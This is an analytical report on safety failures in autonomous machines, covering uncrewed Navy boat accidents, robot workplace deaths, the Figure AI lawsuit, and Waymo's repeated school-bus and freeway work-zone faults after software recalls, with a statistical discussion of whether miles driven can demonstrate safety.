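On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether it came from a person or a technical fault.

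Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), explains this more fully. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that unlocked the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to one. The boat sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side, and the captain of the towboat had no way to take control.

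The operator's slip triggered the incident, but the design let one mistaken message start the engine of a boat under tow. The boat's distance rule may have worked as written. Like AECL with the Therac-25, the boat's designers had relied on software where a physical interlock could have blocked the command. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands. Interlocks and engine cut-offs were common long before 2025, so this was an avoidable engineering failure. L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software, said that the operator was not its employee.

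In July, an uncrewed boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat hit it at speed and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat from the footage as probably a Saronic Corsair and the other as probably a BlackSea GARC. Jeans, who broke the story for Reuters, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both the June and July incidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

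| Test | Software | Operators | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, boats idle | Boats rejected their inputs | Sailors accused Anduril's staff of misguiding them | Cause not public |
| June, towboat capsizes | Autonomous mode moved a boat under tow | Someone on the dock sent the wrong message | One remote message could release the lock |
| July, boats collide | One boat stalled | Unspecified human error | Reported breakdown between onboard and outside software |

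After the July collision, the Pentagon's innovation unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to Jeans. L3Harris defended its product's safety. The public evidence doesn't show whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, detected it too late or received a bad command, so outsiders can't tell which practice would have prevented the collision.

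A less dramatic accident is better documented because the NTSB investigated it. In August 2024, a motorboat on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot uncrewed boat that was collecting water samples for a federal science agency. The uncrewed boat was hard to detect and its operators were not monitoring it properly, according to *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026). *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) puts the damage at $186,000 for the uncrewed boat and $100,000 for the motorboat. The NTSB made six recommendations and noted that no standard covers how visible such boats must be.

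### Deaths and injuries at work

Robots kill few workers. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) searched federal records and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. That is fewer than two a year, compared with more than 4,500 deaths a year from all work injuries in the US. Stationary robots accounted for 83 percent of the robot-related deaths. In 78 percent, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

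Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied serious injuries that American employers reported to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2015 to 2022, and identified 77 robot accidents. Stationary robots were involved in 54 accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mostly to legs and feet. The true number must be higher, because the data leave out states that run their own safety programmes, including Michigan and California.

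Nearly all of these machines were probably conventional. A factory arm that repeats a programmed path can kill someone standing in that path even when it moves exactly as programmed. In 1984, a die-casting worker in Michigan died after being caught between the back of a robot and a steel post. NIOSH responded that December by recommending fences with gates that stop the robot when opened, and sensors as a backup. A 1989 federal rule requires employers to cut off a machine's power and lock it off before maintenance. So when a robot crushes a technician inside a fence with the power on, the accident was usually avoidable, though the employer may be more at fault than the robot's maker.

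One death in South Korea is more relevant to concerns about machine perception. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-sorting plant grabbed a robotics company employee who was checking its sensors and pushed him against a conveyor belt. The news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers. Better recognition might have saved him, but so would cutting the power, or limiting the robot to a slow speed if it had to be running for the check.

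Robots can also injure people without touching them. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal analysed internal Amazon records from 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries were over 50 percent more common in warehouses with robots. Workers there no longer had to walk between shelves, and Amazon expected them to handle many more items an hour. Amazon disputed that its warehouses were unsafe. If Reveal is right, the hazard was the pace managers set, which better robot software would not have removed.

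### The Figure AI lawsuit

Figure AI is a Californian company that makes humanoid robots controlled largely by neural networks. In November 2025, its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it in federal court, claiming that the company had fired him that September for raising safety concerns.

Gruendel alleges he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. The complaint says a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors who then put money into the company. Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that the allegations were false.

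These claims remain unproven. Federal cases of this kind do not normally reach trial within a year, and even a verdict for Gruendel might establish only why he lost his job. If the documents show that Figure measured dangerous forces and then dropped the safeguards against them, that would be a failure of both management and engineering. The refrigerator door incident would be a near miss, since the complaint does not say that the robot hurt anyone.

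There seems to be no public investigation report on any injury caused by a humanoid robot, in 2026 or earlier. That is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids work close to people and their makers have little reason to publish near misses.

### What nobody has to report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and driver assistance. No comparable federal rule covers learned controllers in other machines. Employers must tell OSHA about deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes, but not whether a neural network was controlling the robot. Layne had to find robot deaths by searching for keywords. The Waco cable strike was the best available warning of the crash in Michigan, but the NTSB did not investigate it because it was too minor to meet the agency's threshold.

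Volunteers and private groups also keep lists of incidents, which can be no better than the news they draw on. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated summary, repeats the disputed claim about rain as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* attributes the Navy capsizing to an inadvertent command, which was the Navy's explanation before Manson gave an account of the dock operator and the lock. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* logged the Michigan crash within days, but the people who run a registry like this have no power to demand flight data.

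A useful reporting rule would cover unexpected movements and near misses as well as injuries. Each report would need to include:

- the software version and what had changed since the last one
- whether a learned component was choosing the movement
- which safeguards were on, and whether any of them acted
- the recorded sensor data and commands, kept for investigators

Companies will worry about lawsuits and trade secrets. Aviation partly addresses these worries with a confidential reporting system, run by NASA since 1976, which removes names before publishing accounts of near misses. Regulators would also need to know how many hours each type of robot works. Without that figure, 77 accidents in eight years could mean that robots are very safe or that few of them worked near people.

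## Why did Waymo's cars repeat errors after software fixes?

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,500 driverless cars in the United States. It has a safety case, committees that review problems on the road and a staged procedure for releasing software, and it has described much of this publicly. Uber had no formal safety plan when its car killed Elaine Herzberg, which explains much about that crash. Waymo's errors are harder to explain. Its cars passed stopped school buses and drove into freeway work zones, and after Waymo changed the software, cars in its fleet did the same things again.

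### Waymo's safety process

Waymo's engineers have published papers on their methods since 2020. The main claim of the safety case is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The engineers sort hazards into those that arise from the design of the vehicle and its computers, from the way the car drives, and from the running of the service, including its remote assistants.

Waymo holds a readiness review before a new software release. Reviewers judge the release against set criteria, such as predicted collisions and how well the cars follow traffic rules. Part of the fleet gets the release first. Staff then monitor the cars, a Field Safety Committee decides how to respond to problems, and a Safety Board decides whether to file a recall.

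A manufacturer following UL 4600 would do much the same. But the papers describe how Waymo intends to work, and outsiders cannot watch the reviews. Waymo's recall reports are more revealing because they record what the committees did about particular faults and when.

### How the school bus fault got in

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta stopped to let students off, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A Waymo car came from a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near the students. That October, NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) based on a media report. The agency thought earlier incidents of this kind were very likely, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

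In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. Its explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), comes down to four steps:

1. The car stops for a school bus, or slows down to stop.
2. Its software concludes that the car is in the way of the bus, or of another vehicle that should have priority.
3. A feature that keeps the car from blocking such vehicles calls for it to move.
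4. The car drives on while the bus still has its lights flashing or its arm out.

The fault was a regression, since the feature in step 3 already existed when it appeared. Waymo says the fault began only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes decided that a car waiting for a school bus was in someone's way. This account comes only from Waymo, and blaming one release makes the problem look contained, but Waymo gave it in a formal filing to a regulator that can punish false filings.

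The new prediction method also exposed an older weakness. The software could prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, which had apparently caused no harm until August. Waymo's fix changed that priority. With Boeing's MCAS, too, a change to one part of the design made an old assumption dangerous.

Testing a written requirement before every release, a practice known at the time, would probably have exposed this. It is easy to write a requirement that a car stopped for a bus with flashing lights must stay there until the lights go off. Testers could have checked this on a closed course, with the car placed so that it blocked the bus or another vehicle. They would not have needed to know about the change in prediction, only to think of a waiting car being in the way, and Waymo had already built a feature for cars that are in the way. By this report's test, the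 original fault was probably an avoidable engineering failure.

### What a staged release can catch

Releasing software to a few cars first limits the damage a new fault can do, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the school bus fault. Most of the fleet had the faulty software for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November. At two million miles a week, that is about 18 million miles, or one citation per 1.5 million miles.

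Suppose Waymo had tried the release on a twentieth of its cars for four weeks. (The size and length of this trial are invented.) Those cars would have driven 400,000 miles, and the chance that none of them received a citation is

$$e^{-400{,}000/1{,}500{,}000} \approx 0.77$$

So about three in four such trials would have produced no citation. Waymo's monitoring improves the odds of detecting the fault, because many incidents never lead to a citation. Waymo learned of the first incident it now attributes to the fault, also on 22 September, from its monitoring and not from the police.

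Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee approved a correction outside the normal release schedule. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November, so the last car was updated eight weeks after the first known incident. Most of the A320s with faulty software in 2025 went back to the previous version. Waymo wrote new software instead, and the recall report gives no reason for this choice. One possible reason is that the older version lacked later fixes for other faults.

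### Buses passed after the fix

Waymo said it believed the software update made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it updated the software. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that does not explain later incidents. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

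To help, the district had lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different makers, and Waymo had brought two cars for a four-hour test. A district official said two or three more violations followed.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car coming toward a stopped school bus was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

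This failure had a different cause from the one Waymo's recall had addressed, though the hazard was the same. The software stopped the car and kept it there until a person gave it a wrong answer. The design relied too heavily on that one person. A wrong "yes" would have delayed the passengers or other drivers, while a wrong "no" could have led the car to hit a child, so the car could have asked for a second opinion before passing anything it suspected was a school bus. Waymo had reason to consider this risk beforehand, because NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, opened with a question about the part remote assistants played in deciding whether a car could pass a stopped school bus.

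In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after the date when Waymo said every car had the fix, though the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

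Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in general use for only about two months, so most incidents could have come after the fix even at a much lower rate, if NHTSA counted over a longer period. Waymo's statement leaves out incidents that nobody cited, and school buses run much less in summer. It would be more useful to compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the fix. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each car had encountered a stopped bus, but neither has published the answer.

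### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Based on its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

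That comparison is about braking. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) raises the question of whether the car was cautious enough before it braked, given the school, the children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. A careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph. Koopman made a similar point about the Cruise car that sped up toward a pedestrian in a crosswalk. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the Waymo crash, but neither has published findings on it, so it should not yet count for or against Waymo's engineering.

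### Freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and, for the autumn, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describe most of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information on closures |
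| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | |
| 9 November | Three more | California's ban, a national pause and another recall |

The June recall covered cars and software going back to March 2022, and Waymo did not blame a particular release. That suggests the performance shortfall had existed from the start and became visible once many of the cars were driving on freeways. Waymo said that in the May incidents the software sometimes failed to recognise the work zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, in which the car also broke a basic rule because the software gave priority to something else.

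The June software recognized work zones better, changed the ranking, and made the car slow down when it might be in a work zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began updating cars on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

The cars were entering closed lanes again by October. In November, a Waymo car tried to get past a California Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers says the Waymo briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked its way. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, and stands until Waymo corrects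 the problems.

Waymo then took its cars off all freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that they had been using freeways in five of Waymo's 13 service areas. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each seeming to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One is for closed freeway lanes. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

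The other recall concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The software seems to have dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer. Uber's and Cruise's cars had also lost track of people before hitting them. Lorries often hide road users from view, so after two published cases, every robotaxi maker's standard tests should have included one in which someone disappears for a few seconds. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November.

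### Why one fix leaves gaps

Engineers correct a learned controller with new training data because it has no line of code for "closed lane" that they could edit. They collect recordings of the failures, add simulated variations, retrain the network and check that it now gives the right answer. It will probably do better in scenes like the ones they collected. But road crews close lanes with cones, barrels, signs, parked trucks and people waving flags, in any weather, and a network that has learned to stay out of lanes closed by cones may still drive past a lone truck with a flashing arrow. The Phoenix cars missed signs and the Bay Area cars went between cones, so a correction based only on the April recordings could easily have left the May failure uncorrected.

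Retraining can also damage behaviour that worked before, because the same parameters help the network to recognise many different things. Imagine a car that has to handle 1,000 kinds of situation, and suppose each new release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the car worse at any one of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that a release makes at least one kind worse is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

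These numbers are invented, but they show why a system with many behaviours can still have many regressions when the risk for each behaviour is low. The usual defence is regression testing, in which engineers store every past failure as a test and run all the tests before each release. This is good at catching old faults that come back, but it does little against variants that nobody has recorded.

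Some fixes also replace one error with another. A car that recognises closures more readily will sometimes brake for cones a crew has left on the shoulder, and on a freeway the vehicle behind may hit it. A car that gives less weight to other hazards to stay out of a work zone may pass closer to a stalled vehicle. The feature behind the school bus fault also had a sensible purpose, because fire crews and bus drivers need robotaxis to get out of their way.

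Machine learning explains only some of Waymo's record, however. Waymo's school bus fix addressed how the software ranked two goals, and the wrong answer in January came from a person. Waymo has not said in its recall reports which of the other faults were in learned components.

### Weak change control, or an open-ended problem?

One explanation is that Waymo released changes without enough checking and then declared the faults fixed too soon. An update introduced the school bus fault, and incidents continued after Waymo's remedy for it. The cars were also entering closed lanes again within about three months of the June recall's remedy. Waymo's engineers had listed the right hazards, and it was foreseeable that a robotaxi would meet school buses and roadworks.

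Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, however, described the school bus recall as part of a commitment to continuous improvement, and the company calls its latest recalls standard steps in its approach to safety. It also says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do, though that claim depends on how one counts crashes and miles. On this view, unusual situations will keep arising on the road, and a responsible company finds them, restricts its cars and reports what it has found. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and May on its own initiative, whereas Cruise hid its worst failure from regulators. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed lanes.

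Waymo's openness has limits, though. It decided on the school bus recall six weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation, and in November, California acted before Waymo took its cars off the state's freeways.

The comparison with human drivers is also weaker than it looks for school buses. Five human drivers passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, so people break this law often. But those drivers made separate mistakes, whereas a fault in Waymo's software is in every car and Waymo can remove it from all of them at once, so it is reasonable to expect more of Waymo.

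Waymo's choices about where and when to keep driving are easier to judge than its software. In May 2026 it issued a recall because its cars sometimes slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. While it worked on a final remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. After its cars entered freeway work zones, it kept them off freeways. In both cases, Waymo restricted the conditions in which its cars could drive, known as the operational design domain, until the software could cope. In Austin, the school district repeatedly asked Waymo to stop driving in the mornings and afternoons when students were using the buses, but Waymo continued. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have contained the hazard whatever its cause, including a remote assistant's mistake. Waymo's decision to keep driving is the strongest evidence that the violations after the fix involved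 an avoidable failure, more of management than of programming.

The freeway case is less clear. Even a careful developer's cars could have entered a closed lane in May, after the April incidents, because the closure was of a different kind. The autumn incidents are harder to excuse, since by then Waymo had halted freeway driving twice and had told NHTSA that it had a remedy. How much Waymo is at fault for them depends on what it tested before 25 June, when its cars returned to freeways nine days after the first of them got the new software. If the tests covered many kinds of closures on many roads, the cars in the October incidents probably met rare variants. If the tests mostly replayed the incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area, Waymo had shown only that its cars would no longer make the mistakes it already knew about.

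## Can miles driven show that a machine is safe?

Waymo's best answer to its critics is its crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo puts their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone at 0.01 per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. If its cars hurt that many fewer people, it is reasonable to ask how much their mistakes around school buses and closed lanes matter.

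### Waymo's record

The gap is wide for most kinds of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
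| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, or 841 fewer. It also had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so if someone hits a Waymo car from behind at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo.

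This supports a strong argument for judging safety by results. Safety engineering exists to prevent injuries, and the number of injuries measures its success more directly than any document. Boeing had plenty of documents, and they did not prevent its crashes. A crash count also includes the effects of hazards that nobody thought of, which a safety case cannot cover. The safety benefit also grows as the machines are used more. Waymo (2026) estimated in June that at more than four million miles a week, its cars were preventing one serious crash every eight days.

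### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Nobody records every mile that people drive, so Waymo's researchers have to construct the comparison:

1. They take police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by everyone's mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
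3. They add injury crashes that people never reported to the police, using a national estimate that 32 percent go unreported.
4. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

The third step is the least certain, since reporting habits differ between cities. It raises the benchmark by almost half, from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without it, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent below the benchmark. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. It also lacks the data to match the benchmark to the times of day when its cars drive.

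The rates for serious crashes imply that Waymo had about three, where human drivers would have had 58. Luck is a poor explanation for the gap, even though three is a small count. Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals, a standard method for counts of rare events. For a count of three, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85 percent below the human benchmark of 58.

Missing records are a bigger worry, because Waymo needs the police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three additional serious crashes would double the count, but the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

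Kusano and five colleagues, all Waymo researchers, published a peer-reviewed version of this comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo has since applied the same methods to nearly five times the distance.

### Checks by outsiders

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. They dealt with unreported crashes differently. Companies have had to report even trivial scrapes to NHTSA, so the researchers read the description of each incident from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart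 Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower.

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo drove about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would have had roughly two crashes over that distance. The San Francisco result is harder to discount. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, but that figure measures a different outcome against a different benchmark. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent ideas about what is worth reporting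 to the police may explain the weaker result.

The IIHS analysis is independent, but some of its data came from Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions of its own crashes. This matters because a company can file a false report, as Cruise did with NHTSA, though it would struggle to hide hundreds of injury crashes from police, hospitals and insurers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of the rate. This doesn't require mileage, so the study could include every company that reports to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. This supports the idea that the driverless cars' remaining crashes are often caused by someone else, but it cannot show how often driverless cars crash.

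Jang also measured a bias in the injury figures, which arises because the car was empty in 52 percent of driverless crashes, leaving fewer people to hurt. Someone was injured in 28 percent of driverless crashes and 66 percent of human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. They cannot account for most of Waymo's lower crash rate, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down 82 percent.

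Another complaint is that the average human driver is too weak a benchmark, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed the complaint in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent-model cars. Insurers want more evidence before they price driverless miles differently. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that their trade association is still asking for credible data on the frequency, severity and cause of losses and on repair costs.

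These objections are far too small to overturn the result. Waymo's fleet very probably injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where it operates. Its record does not establish the same for other companies, most of which do not publish the mileage needed to check.

### Three divided by n

A simple formula shows how much a clean record can prove. Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile. The chance that it covers $n$ miles without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If this chance is below 5 percent, a clean record would be a surprise, so statisticians treat higher failure rates as ruled out with 95 percent confidence. The highest rate that remains plausible is

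$$\lambda_{max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that its failure rate is below some limit, a fleet must therefore drive about three times the distance in which one failure would be expected at that limit.

| Claim | Clean record needed | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes are rarer than the human benchmark (0.21 per million miles) | 14 million miles | under 4 weeks |
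| Deaths are rarer than the US average (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles | 16 months |
| Fewer than one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | about 150 years |

The first two times assume four million miles a week, and the last assumes 4,488 cars running 12 hours a day.

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's fleet is now large enough to cover it in 16 months, but only because the cars are already in service, which exposes the public to any failures that occur along the way.

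Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but the test also requires that there be no deaths in crashes of any kind. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries, because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as deadly as human drivers. Waymo would take over 40 years to drive that far at its current pace.

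Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered testing flight software against a similar limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If software failed at that rate, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

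Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to record how reliability improves as engineers fix bugs, then extrapolate. Using data from a programming experiment, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The second is to combine programs written by different teams, as aircraft makers do. But nobody can test whether the programs fail independently. If two programs fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure.

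Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that someone with no prior knowledge of a program, who has seen it run for a given time without failing, should give it an even chance of failing before it has run for the same time again. After a thousand hours without failure, that person should give the program an even chance of lasting another thousand hours and have very little confidence that it will last another million. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a simple design or long experience with similar products.

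### What the totals leave out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways, where California has barred the cars and Waymo has stopped using them. The researchers say they will report on freeways when the cars have driven enough miles there.

The crash rate also excludes violations that don't lead to a collision. A Waymo car could drive past a school bus while children were crossing, and the rate would stay the same unless it hit someone. Waymo also leaves out crashes that its car may have helped cause without making contact. Police records of human crashes leave out such vehicles too, so the comparison is fair, but neither set of figures includes this kind of harm.

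The largest gap comes from software updates. Each release changes the system Waymo is measuring, and the 271.3 million miles combine all the releases since the service began. Waymo responds that splitting the miles into smaller groups would give less certain results, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of other safety technology, such as automatic braking. Recent software also accounts for a large share of the total, since the cars drove nearly a fifth of the miles between April and June 2026.

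But if the whole fleet used one release for nine weeks, about as long as most of the cars had the school bus fault, it would drive 36 million miles at four million miles a week. If nobody were seriously hurt, the highest plausible rate of serious crashes would be 3/36, or 0.08 per million miles, well below the human benchmark. The highest plausible rate of deaths would be 8.3 per 100 million miles, almost eight times the US average. Waymo would probably replace the software before it had driven enough miles to estimate the death rate more precisely.

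### When old miles still count

Some of the miles driven before an update should still count as evidence after it. Littlewood and Strigini write that experience with an earlier version is still informative if the change is small and the parts of the system interact simply enough for engineers to show what the change can affect. A robotaxi's driving record still applies after it gets a new payment screen, but not after its perception network is retrained, at least until tests show how the new network behaves. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that the only direct evidence of a good fix is a long run without trouble afterwards.

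The surroundings also have to stay similar to those where the miles were driven. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its figures nor its benchmark includes driving in snow.

Old miles can also be evidence about the company's way of making software, even when the software itself has changed. If a method has succeeded in all of $n$ attempts, and one starts with no opinion about it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

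$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After 50 good releases (an invented number), the formula gives a 51/52, or 98 percent, chance that the next release will be good. That is encouraging for a phone app, but a one-in-52 chance of a bad release is high for a fleet of thousands of cars. The formula also assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones.

Waymo has kept its crash rates low through many releases and in five metropolitan areas, so its next release will probably also be good at avoiding common crashes. But this record is probably much weaker evidence that a release has not broken some particular behaviour. The August 2025 release, for example, broke one even though Waymo's injury figures stayed excellent.

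### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman thinks the industry relies too heavily on testing. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports a talk in which he called it a "big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". In his view, anyone who builds AI that acts in the physical world needs at least a basic knowledge of safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and how people interact with computers. A test drive can reveal that a car fails to detect a pedestrian, but not that it has a security weakness nobody has exploited yet or that a remote assistant will give it a wrong answer next month.

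Koopman also objects to treating safety as a single average. In work with the law professor William Widen, he describes a safe system as one that meets every constraint in a set, so doing very well on one does not excuse failing another. A robotaxi fleet should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but it should also not shift risk onto vulnerable people, drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human, or repeat a dangerous mistake its maker knows about.

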